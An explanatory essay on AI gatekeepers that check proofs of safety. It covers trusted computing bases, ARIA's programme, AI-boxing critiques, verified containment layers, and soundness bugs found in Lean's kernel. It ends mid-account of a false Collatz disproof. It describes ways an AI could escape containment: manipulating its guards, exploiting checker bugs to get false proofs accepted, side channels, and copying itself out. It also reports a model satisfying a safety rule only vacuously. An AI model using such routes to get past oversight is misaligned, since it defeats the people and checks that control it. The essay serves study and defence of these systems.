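# What a formally verified AI gatekeeper still has to trust

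## Gatekeepers, trusted computing bases and the objection to AI boxing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a written requirement. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 chip designers routinely used automated provers to check their work. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to the newer problem of how to use an AI that nobody fully understands and that may be far more intelligent than its makers. They propose a system called a gatekeeper. The AI must supply a proof that each output meets a formal safety specification, and the gatekeeper lets the output take effect only after checking that the proof is valid.

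A gatekeeper is attractive because nobody then has to trust the AI. But people still have to trust the gatekeeper program, the compiler that built it, the operating system and chip it runs on, and the factory that made the chip. A flaw in any of these could let through an action that a correct check would have stopped. The value of the gatekeeper's guarantee depends on how much of this stack people can verify rather than simply rely on.

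### How a check runs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the boldest case for the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that this makes proof the best instrument people have for controlling one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names the parts of such a system. The specification states formally what the system must or must not do. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The world model is needed because people care about outcomes, such as blackouts, and without one a specification can forbid only outputs, such as "open switch 12".

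Suppose an AI helps to run an electricity grid and proposes to move load from one line to another. Along with the proposal it sends a certificate, a machine-readable proof that a checker can verify without trusting its author. The gatekeeper takes the proposed action *a* and writes out the statement that needs proving: for every state *w* of the grid that the model *M* allows, given the latest readings, carrying out *a* in *w* keeps every line below its limit. In symbols,

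∀*w* ∈ *M*: Safe(*w*, *a*).

A program called a proof checker then goes through the certificate line by line. Each line must be an axiom, a fact from the model, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by the rules of a fixed logic. If every line passes and the proof ends in exactly the required statement, the gatekeeper releases the action. Otherwise it blocks it.

The gatekeeper has to build the statement to be proved itself, from the same action that it will later release, because an AI free to choose its own theorem could send a valid proof of something irrelevant. Blocking an action also has to be safe, and doing nothing may be dangerous for a moving car or a live power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a backup controller to their sketch of a self-driving system, with its own smaller specification, for when the main system's assumptions stop holding.

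Tegmark and Omohundro allow for proofs checked in advance as well as in real time. An engineer might certify a whole controller once, before it runs, instead of having a gatekeeper check every action. The guarantee can be absolute or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

The scheme descends from proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the computer scientist George Necula and his 1998 thesis. Proof-carrying code lets a host safely run a program from a stranger. The stranger supplies a proof that the program obeys the host's safety policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. Early policies were modest, such as never treating a number as a memory address. The host does not need to know who wrote the program or whether somebody altered it on the way, because it runs an altered program only if the proof still holds, in which case the program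 still obeys the policy. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical machines. They propose that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a graphics processor would contain secure hardware that requires a proof before the machine acts.

### Why the AI may write the proof but not the checker

All this is useful only because checking a proof takes less intelligence than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidate proofs that are 100 symbols long. Blind search is hopeless at that scale, so a prover needs something like insight, such as a good guess at a halfway point. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that such a guess replaces one search through 2²ⁿ candidates for a proof of length 2*n* with two searches through 2ⁿ candidates each. For *n* = 50, this reduces the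 total from about 10³⁰ candidates to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The checker avoids all of this. It is given one string and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, for example whether "P" and "if P then Q" both appear above a line that reads "Q". This only requires comparing symbols. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and conclude that people need to understand only the checker, not the AI or even the proof.

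Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. An AI that wrote its own checker could build one that accepts anything, and its certificates would then not be evidence that the code meets its specification. The rule is also easy to follow, because a checker of a few hundred lines is short enough for one careful person to write and another to read. People also write the specification, though Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help them notice what they have left out.

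In 2023 the weak point of the plan was the search for proofs. The best system Tegmark and Omohundro could cite proved 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems, and they conceded that AI could not yet verify code on its own at the scale they needed. That gap has closed quickly. By 2025 off-the-shelf language models could produce a program and its proof from a bare specification for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and for 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British public research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), reports these figures and concludes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

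However, the same call explains that better search is also more likely to exploit a soundness bug in the checker, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Developers train these models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, so a proof that exploits the bug earns the reward just as a valid proof does. A strong enough search will tend to find such bugs even if the model has no malicious intent. This is why ARIA lists the checker itself among the things it wants teams to verify.

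### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA has made the most direct attempt to build a gatekeeper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, uses "gatekeeper" more broadly than the definition above. Its gatekeeper includes AI models that help experts write the world model and the specification, AI models that search for proofs, and a training process that turns a powerful AI into a controller simple enough to verify. Only the last stage, a proof checker "that is itself formally verified", decides what passes. The AI components can fail without letting anything dangerous out, provided human experts have audited the world model, which Dalrymple calls a root of trust.

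The original plan also had a political aim, which has since receded. If a gatekeeper worked in one valuable domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, governments might agree that powerful AI should run only behind one. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had beaten expectations, so the skills ARIA had meant to pay for would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann then took over as director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18m from machine learning to verification tools and describes timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow as now "less likely". ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for power grids and other physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity.

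ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now builds parts that a gatekeeper would need and no longer tries to get the world to adopt one. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59m in total funding, of which £22m goes to eight cybersecurity projects whose targets include containing AI agents. The call for proposals described eight-week cycles in which the builders would spend six weeks building and proving, a hired team of attackers would spend one week trying to break the result, and the last week would be for learning from it. The programme ends in late 2027.

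One of Ammann's goals conflicts with the argument that a checker can be trusted because it is small. The new tools are meant to check proofs in parallel, close to the models that produce them, and to recheck only what has changed. Large groups of AI agents would need that speed. But a fast, parallel, incremental checker is a bigger program than 300 lines of Python, and unless its designers keep a small core that makes the final decision, all the added code has to be trusted too.

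### The trusted computing base

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but is not proved correct as part of that guarantee. Calling a component "trusted" means that its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

The idea of a trusted computing base (TCB) grew out of work on military computers. An operating-system kernel is the privileged program that isolates other programs from one another and controls the hardware, and designers in the 1970s hoped that verifying it would be enough to make a system secure. John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) pointed out that security also depended on "trusted processes", programs with permission to break the ordinary access rules. Rushby took the TCB to be the kernel and the trusted processes together.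 The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, widened the term to all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. In 1992 Butler Lampson and colleagues defined the TCB more practically, as the small part of a system that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger part that can misbehave without affecting security.

A gatekeeper puts the AI in that larger part, which is the whole point of having one. What remains in the TCB looks roughly like this:

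| Layer | Its job in the check | What its failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Decides whether a certificate is valid | Accept a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn the checker's source code into a running program | Run something other than the code that people reviewed |
| Shim (unverified connecting code) | Carries actions and verdicts between the checker and the outside world | Release a different action from the one with the proof |
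| Operating-system kernel | Keeps other programs away from the checker and the devices | Let a program change the verdict or go round the checker |
| Processor and memory | Execute the instructions and hold the data | Turn a "no" into a "yes" by flipping a bit |
| Attestation and keys | Show others which software is running | Let an impostor pass for the gatekeeper |
| Build, factory and delivery | Make and install everything above | Put in a component that somebody has altered |

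The shim is easy to overlook, but a perfect proof checker achieves nothing if the AI can reach the outside world by another route. Security engineers have long asked for "complete mediation", meaning that every request goes through the check. One of ARIA's example projects is to prove this property for AI systems, by showing that every message, tool call or command to a machine must pass the declared checks in order. Such a proof would establish that the checks happen, but not that they are good.

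The factory is on the list because manufacturing can compromise a chip even when its design is sound. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which somebody adds a hidden capacitor during manufacture, which no proof about the design would reveal. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a back door.

Engineers can shorten the list of components that must be trusted, working from the top down. Once someone has proved a compiler correct, users no longer have to trust the compiler itself, but they do have to trust whatever checked the proof. ARIA describes the goal as pushing the proof boundary down from source code to compiled program to processor, because attackers can still target any layer below the boundary.

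### When the specification is wrong

A gatekeeper can also fail when every layer works correctly. If the specification leaves out some harm, the AI can supply a valid proof, the checker can rightly accept it, and the harm can still occur. ARIA distinguishes this failure, an incomplete specification, from two other ways a verified system can go wrong: the threat model may omit a real line of attack, or the TCB may rest on an assumption that fails in use.

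Writing a good specification is hard, perhaps harder than anything in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and any measurable proxy for it may stop matching actual harm once a capable AI starts to optimise against it. The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe within the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand.

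These failures come from a specification that doesn't capture what was intended, so a better chip or compiler would not prevent them. The TCB matters when the specification is right but an action that violates it still gets out.

### What the critics of boxing predicted

People suggested AI boxing, a simpler barrier, long before anyone proposed a proof-checking gatekeeper. Boxing means keeping an AI safe by restricting its channels to the outside world, for example by putting it in a locked room with no network connection and perhaps a single text terminal. People raised objections to the idea early on.

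In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, informally tested some people's claim that they would never let a boxed AI out. He played the AI in a text chat of at least two hours. The other player, called the Gatekeeper in the rules, could refuse everything but had to keep talking. Real-world bribes were against the rules. Two people played, and both let the "AI" out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. This is thin evidence, because there were only five games, the players were self-selected volunteers, and Yudkowsky never published the conversations. It does show that some of the guards let the AI out despite having firmly resolved not to, even though their opponent was only human.

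In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers considered growing an AI inside a simulated world from which no information escapes. He found that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because people can't learn anything from it without observing it, and observing it already lets information out. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) connected this problem to Lampson's 1973 question of how to stop ordinary software from passing on secrets through channels that weren't designed for communication. For example, one program can signal to another on the same machine by making the machine run slower or faster. Yampolskiy proposed severely limiting what people may ask the AI and the form its answers may take.

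The same year, *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. It discussed physical isolation, rules for the human handlers and controls on the AI's motives, and judged an oracle safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In 2016 *The AGI Containment Problem*, by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, treated building a container for testing an AI with unknown motives as an engineering project. They worried that the AI might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

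This literature makes two separate claims. The first is that a sufficiently clever AI will persuade, bribe or frighten somebody into opening the box. The second is that hardware and software have flaws and side effects, and a sufficiently clever AI will find one that lets it reach the outside. The claims are independent because a guard can give in even if the machine is flawless, and a signal can bypass even an incorruptible guard.

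The proof-checking gatekeeper was meant to answer both objections, that an AI could manipulate the people guarding it and that it could exploit flaws in the machines containing it. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect advanced AI to manipulate humans through "persuasion, bribery or blackmail", so they want secure hardware, with exact conditions for each action, to replace human discretion at the critical moment. A program that only compares symbols can't be manipulated in these ways. They would address the second objection by extending verification down through the operating system to the hardware until there is no flaw left to find. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach agnostic about which boxing method, if any, contains the AI. If the verifier shows that an output is safe, the guarantee holds for that output however the AI produced it.

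The reply about people is the better of the two, but it mostly moves the human weakness elsewhere. Nobody can persuade the checker, but people still write the specification, audit the world model, install updates and have the authority to switch the gatekeeper off. A released output may also be a message to a human reader, so the specification has to cover whether the message manipulates that reader.

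In 2023, the reply about machines was still mostly a plan. Tegmark and Omohundro listed a framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that attackers had already broken formally verified systems through the physical hardware they ran on. The gatekeeper also adds a target that the plain box did not have, the checker, which must read every certificate file the adversary writes.

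In its 2026 call, ARIA limits its claim that defenders can win to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending bits to code over a network or a bus. A footnote excludes social engineering, badly configured systems, compromised supply chains and physical side channels, which the agency leaves to other defences. These exclusions cover most of what critics of AI boxing had warned about. ARIA estimates in the same document that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.

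## A verified containment layer and the list of things it trusts

Some gatekeepers already exist as small working programs, and their designers list what people must still trust. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified one built on PocketFlow, a minimal agentic framework. An agentic framework is ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions, such as reading a file or calling a tool. They call the framework the containment layer because an AI that can act only through the framework can do only what it allows.

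Moon and Varshney certify this gatekeeper once, before it runs, so the AI supplies no certificates. The gatekeeper checks each proposed action against fixed rules, which works for rules a program can decide on the spot, such as a requirement that a tool be on an approved list. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires a proof with every tool call, so it can enforce rules that no quick test could settle.

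### An AI that may do anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their model in Dafny and represent the AI as a method with no body. The declaration gives Dafny only the type of value the method returns, so Dafny has to prove its theorems for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The type here is called Action and has four variants.

The safety policy restricts boundary events, meaning what the framework does to the outside world. It may read files only inside a workspace folder, call tools only from an approved list, and take steps only until it reaches a limit. If the AI asks for a forbidden file, the framework emits an event that has no effect. Formally, the policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before a step, the AI's action, the resulting event and the state afterwards. According to the main theorem, for every strategy the AI could use to choose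 its actions, and for every step *i* of the run,

Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁).

The AI's strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Moon writes in *Containment Verification*, a talk announcement from Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, that the proof applies even to a superintelligent or adversarial system. That is correct within the model, because a cleverer AI has the same four kinds of action. But it might also find a way to affect the world without issuing an Action, which the theorem does not cover.

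### Invariants and refinement

One part of the proof shows that a simple, abstract model of the framework obeys the policy. The other shows that a more detailed model can do only what the abstract model can do.

The abstract part uses an invariant, a statement about the system's state that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and rules out a violation. Suppose an agent may read at most three files. The state is the number of reads so far, *n*, and a switch that is either open or closed. The agent can ask to read or wait. If the switch is open, a read adds one to *n*, and the switch closes when *n* reaches 3. Every other request changes nothing.

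The obvious invariant is *n* ≤ 3. It is true of every state the system can reach, but the step-by-step proof fails. The state "*n* = 3, switch open" satisfies *n* ≤ 3, and one more read would give *n* = 4. The system never enters that state, but the invariant has to exclude it. A stronger statement does so:

*n* ≤ 3, and if the switch is open then *n* ≤ 2.

- **Start.** *n* = 0 and the switch is open, so both halves hold.
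- **Step with the switch closed.** Nothing changes, so both halves still hold.
- **Step with the switch open.** *n* is at most 2. Waiting changes nothing. Reading makes *n* at most 3, and if it is exactly 3, the switch closes.
- **Violation.** A fourth read would make *n* = 4, which the invariant excludes.

The argument covers runs of any length and does not depend on why the agent made a request. The invariant for PocketFlow is similar but longer. It limits the step count, ties a "halted" flag to that limit, and requires the recorded history to match the count.

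Now suppose the detailed model stores a list of file names instead of a number. The refinement proof matches the number *n* with any list of length *n*. An empty list matches 0, and whenever the detailed model adds a name, the abstract model can count one more read. Since the count never passes 3, the list never holds more than three names. Moon and Varshney require such a proof to show that the starting states match, that every detailed step has a matching abstract step for the same AI action, and that whenever the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the detailed step satisfies the concrete one.

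A corollary extends the result to the real world by assuming, without proof, that every visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the detailed model. Under that assumption, every visible effect obeys the policy.

### The declared trusted base

Moon and Varshney do not ask anyone to trust the AI, its training or its prompts. They do ask people to trust the following.

**The boundary policy** is the specification, and a small mistake in it can let a harmful action through. The final theorem requires every recorded file path to start with the path of the workspace folder. If the check compares only raw text, it will also accept a path that starts in the workspace and then leads back out, so some other code has to resolve such paths first.

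**The relations between concrete and abstract events.** Moon and Varshney list these relations as trusted, although the theorem itself rules out most mistakes in them. Suppose a relation matched "deleted a file" with "did nothing", so that the abstract model looked safe while the concrete one deleted files. Dafny has to prove that abstract safety implies concrete safety, and it could not prove that a forbidden deletion is allowed just because doing nothing is allowed. A bad relation would do harm if somebody had defined the concrete policy in terms of it, or read the abstract policy as a description of what actually happens.

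**Effect exclusivity** is the assumption of complete mediation, that every real effect passes through the modelled interface. Moon and Varshney warn that effects could bypass the interface through direct Python calls, open network access, flaws in the operating-system kernel or hardware faults. A badly chosen tool can also defeat the assumption. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command it receives, the framework will correctly record a permitted tool call, whatever the AI's command does. Moon and Varshney recommend a narrow interface with an ordinary sandbox underneath it, though nobody has proved the usual sandboxes correct.

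Other designers make the same assumption. The theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) covers only effects that a monitor intercepts before they happen, and excludes information that an agent hides inside a permitted message. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent inside a sandbox that it can reach outside only through approved tools. They then have to trust the sandbox software, a small proof checker and a description of what each tool can do. If a payment tool can charge a fee that its description omits, the agent may exceed its budget even with a valid proof.

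**The Dafny verifier and compiler.** A faulty verifier could accept a false theorem about the framework. A faulty compiler could turn a correct framework into Python that breaks the policy. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that code review and verification both miss such a compiler bug. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) says that nobody has proved either tool correct and that testers have found soundness bugs in both. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) adds the target language's tools to the trusted base, which for PocketFlow means the Python interpreter.

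A language model produces text, so unverified code called the shim has to turn that text into an Action and pass it to the verified loop. If the shim misreads a request for one file as a request for another, the guarantee still holds, because the loop applies the policy to the request it receives. The guarantee fails if the shim passes on something that is not an Action, which is possible because Python does not enforce declared types at runtime. It also fails if the shim affects the outside world directly. The code that carries out approved actions has less room for error, because if it opens a different file from the one the loop approved, the effect no longer matches the event.

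### What Moon and Varshney built and measured

Language models wrote most of the formal material. In Moon and Varshney's pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the models and the proofs. The step that writes the safety property is not given the code, because an AI that reads a program before specifying it may just describe what the program already does. The program would then meet its specification even if it were unsafe.

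The pipeline also tests each specification before the final verification. The file has to parse and type-check. The proof has to fail when the pipeline removes almost all of the invariant, because a proof that still succeeded would show that the specification requires too little. The proof also has to fail when a language model inserts a plausible error into the specification.

Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs, comparing the pipeline with and without the rule that hides the code. Every path through both agents passed the tests, and Dafny proved everything required, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. They also fed the compiled Python a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These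 are good results for a framework with four kinds of action, but Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds, to future work.

Without the rule that hides the code from the language model, all three tests passed and Dafny accepted the proof for the document agent, but nothing limited which documents the agent could read. It was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for safety properties had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model responded to this mismatch by leaving the list of tool calls permanently empty, so the statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true only because there were no recorded tool calls. When the model could not see the code, it treated documents as tool calls, so the statement applied to them.

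Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each safety rule applies to something that can actually happen. Ciliberto and colleagues' system already has a similar safeguard. An agent must prove that every outcome the tool's model allows is acceptable. That would be trivially true if the model allowed no outcomes, so the agent must also prove that it allows at least one.

### Testing a running system against its model

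Moon and Varshney proved their theorem about a model of the framework, and that model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) faced the same gap between model and program in Mashin, a system for running AI workflows, and used large-scale random testing to narrow it.

McCann's central theorem is that no program running under Mashin's checks performs input or output before a check has taken place. The development has 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. The definition of safety is weaker than it first appears, because it relies on a flag that any check sets to true, whatever the result, and that nothing resets. A program that requests permission once, is refused, and then writes to the disk forever would satisfy the definition. Mashin's modelled checks prevent this by sending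 a refused program into an endless loop that does nothing, and McCann proves separately that a denied request causes no input or output.

McCann's trusted base has four items: Rocq's proof kernel, two libraries for reasoning about programs that may run forever, a runtime that faithfully follows the model, and the absence of hidden effects. A proof kernel is less to trust than Dafny's whole verifier. But the length of such a list is a poor measure of how much code people have to trust, because one item can cover a lot of software. The runtime item covers several pieces, including the tool that extracts code from Rocq, the bridge that connects this code to the runtime, the virtual machine and the operating system.

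To test the runtime, McCann wrote a second specification of its permission rules, proved that it fits the main definition of safety, and copied it by hand into a 148-line reference program. McCann then compared the program's decisions with the runtime's on randomly generated requests. The two disagreed on the 188th input, a request to run a command. The specification allowed it, but the runtime refused it because one part of the runtime used a permission name that another part had never defined. Unit tests had missed the bug because each part was correct by itself. The bug made the system too strict, so it did not let anything dangerous through.

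After the repair, McCann checked seven properties on at least 10,000 random inputs each and found no disagreements. Another 36 tests, each matching one theorem, also passed. If the inputs are independent, 10,000 passes without a failure put the failure rate for such inputs below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but much less so about an adversary, who would look for the rare failing input instead of choosing at random.

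McCann is also inconsistent about what was tested. The main account describes a comparison with the production runtime, but the limitations section describes one with a reference interpreter and "not the BEAM runtime directly". (BEAM is the virtual machine that runs Erlang and Elixir.) The bug was in the runtime's own permissions table, which suggests that the tests ran at least some production code.

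*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a similar experience with another system. Engineers compared records of real runs with a formal specification. They found bugs in the implementation that verifying the specification could never have revealed, and safety violations in the specification that were absent from the implementation.

### Where the bugs lay in three verified systems

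Moon and Varshney modelled their proof on IronFleet, a verified distributed system from 2015. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, often keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar.

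The researchers read the code and documentation to find out what each proof assumed, then tried to make the assumptions fail. Their tools duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced false operating system errors. They found 16 bugs, checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others, and reported their findings to the developers. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

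| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found |
| Shim | 11 | A server treated one client command as two |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted every program |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still pass |

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's protocol had been proved correct for a reliable network, but its shim used messages that could arrive twice or not at all, and a late duplicate could overwrite newer data. Verdi's shim deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi's verified code also ran out of memory for nested function calls, because the proof did not limit how much the code could use.

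Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. A gatekeeper that crashes or hangs releases nothing, which is safe when doing nothing is safe. The bug that made Verdi read one command as two is more worrying. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not stop clients from putting those characters inside a command. A gatekeeper with this flaw could check one version of an action and carry out another, unless the check came after the last code that interprets the text.

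The build-tool bug could cause IronFleet's tool to approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The tool ran Dafny on each file and read the printed result. When the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed a summary with no errors and then a message about the crash, but the tool stopped reading after the summary. The crash happened in practice because the IronFleet package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. Moon and Varshney's pipeline also relies on a program that runs Dafny and acts on its result, so it needs protection from the same kind of mistake.

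One of the specification bugs was arguably a disagreement about what the specification should require. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to require the filter.

The lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence that verification works where engineers apply it. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a verified component fails only if its code contains an error and the specification or verifier contains a matching error that hides it. Honest mistakes rarely match this way. The researchers add that correct tools matter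 even more "if the programmer is an adversary", and an AI that writes both the code and the proof could be such an adversary.

Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware, so their finding that bugs clustered at the edges of the verified code partly reflects where they looked. They also studied only three systems, all research prototypes, though *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes, mentions similar shim bugs in a fourth, the verified file system FSCQ.

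IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs, which suggests that designers should keep the shim small. The faulty interface code in the study was typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that simulates network and disk failures, alters code to check whether it still meets the specification, and gives the verifier incorrect programs that it should reject. The toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. It missed the memory problem in Verdi, a Chapar test whose condition was always true, and a flaw that made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it.

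## False theorems accepted by the Lean proof checker in 2026

Fonseca and colleagues did not search the core of the verifier. In 2026 other people searched the core of Lean, often with help from AI models, and found several ways to make it accept false theorems. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for verifying software, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). AI companies now use Lean to check their models' mathematics, which gives people a strong reason to look for its flaws.

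### What the proof kernel decides

Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof of *P* means checking that the value has type *P*, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number. People usually write short commands, which a large program called the elaborator expands into a complete proof. The elaborator can contain bugs without letting in a false theorem, because a much smaller piece of code, the proof kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

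Lean has a statement called False that should have no proof. An accepted proof of False amounts to a contradiction, in which some statement *P* and its opposite, not-*P*, both hold. Any statement *Q* then follows in two steps. Since *P* holds, "*P* or *Q*" holds. Then, since not-*P* also holds, *Q* must hold. *Q* can be anything, including "opening switch 12 keeps every line below its limit".

This is why one flaw is enough to void every guarantee. An AI that had found a proof of False could reuse it in every certificate, adding a line or two to derive whatever safety claim the gatekeeper required. A bug that seems to let in only one false statement is usually just as bad. If the checker accepts a false statement *S*, and somebody can prove not-*S* without using the bug, the two proofs together prove False.

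### Checking a proof that may be dishonest

Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs from malicious ones in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. An honest author may make mistakes but wants a valid proof, while a malicious one tries to trick the system. The developers count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, it is usually enough to look for the two blue check marks in the editor and then list the axioms the proof relies on to check for gaps.

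A malicious proof needs more care because a Lean file can include metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. A metaprogram can change what the text of a theorem means, bypass the elaborator's checks by sending material directly to the proof kernel, or tamper with the user's computer. In January, Hanson (2026) used one to give Lean a "natural number" that was actually negative. Lean accepted contradictory facts about the number's size and a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem derived from them.

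For high-risk cases, among which the developers list "unaligned AI", they recommend a tool called comparator. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the check runs like this:

1. Somebody trustworthy writes the theorem in a "challenge" file and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files inside a sandbox, which limits what a metaprogram can do to the rest of the machine.
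3. Another program exports the results as plain data, a list of definitions and proofs with no code to run.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are identical in both exports, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Lean's proof kernel checks the exported proof from the beginning. Users can also have an independent checker called nanoda do the same.

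Having the trusted side write the theorem is the same precaution as having a gatekeeper build its own statement. Comparator's documentation warns about challenges that leave blanks besides the proof. If a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and leaves a space for the answer, a solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" there and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the Riemann hypothesis holds. Comparator would accept that, so a person or another verifier has to check how the solver filled the space.

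The user still has to trust comparator, the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware underneath. The recommended command works around a known vulnerability in the sandbox, which the developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix. The user also has to trust Lean's proof kernel, though less so with nanoda switched on, because then only one of the two checkers has to be right. The sample configuration in the documentation leaves nanoda off.

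An independent checker is a second proof checker for the same logic, written separately so that it should not share the first one's flaws. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in the programming language Rust, while the official proof kernel is in C++. Running nanoda as a second check takes little time. On the test site Lean Kernel Arena, it checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 16 minutes (*Checker "nanoda"*), while the official kernel takes 34. Another checker, lean4lean, is a weaker safeguard because it is derived directly from the official C++ code and so probably shares some of the same bugs. Its entry on the site, *Checker "lean4lean"*, describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

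### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs in the proof kernels of Rocq and Lean. The search took about 72 hours of compute, and experts gave the model tips. De Moura then argued that independent kernels protect Lean, since one should reject a false proof that another accepts, an argument that was tested by events in July.

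Patrick Hulin found the month's first flaw, a fairly mild one, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The developers fixed it on 22 July in version 4.32.1 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The proof kernel normally checks that each new definition or theorem contains no undefined variables, but it skipped this check for one kind of declaration (OSV, *CVE-2026-72711*). A metaprogram could get the proof kernel to assume False temporarily, withdraw the assumption, and then use the leftover variable as if it were a proof of False. This worked only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the proof kernel, where it could already get false theorems accepted by more direct means. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were not affected.

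Three days later Ramana Kumar published a repository that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had found an exception. Kumar had written the "disproof" with AI assistance. Lean accepted it and reported that it used no axioms, and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it too.

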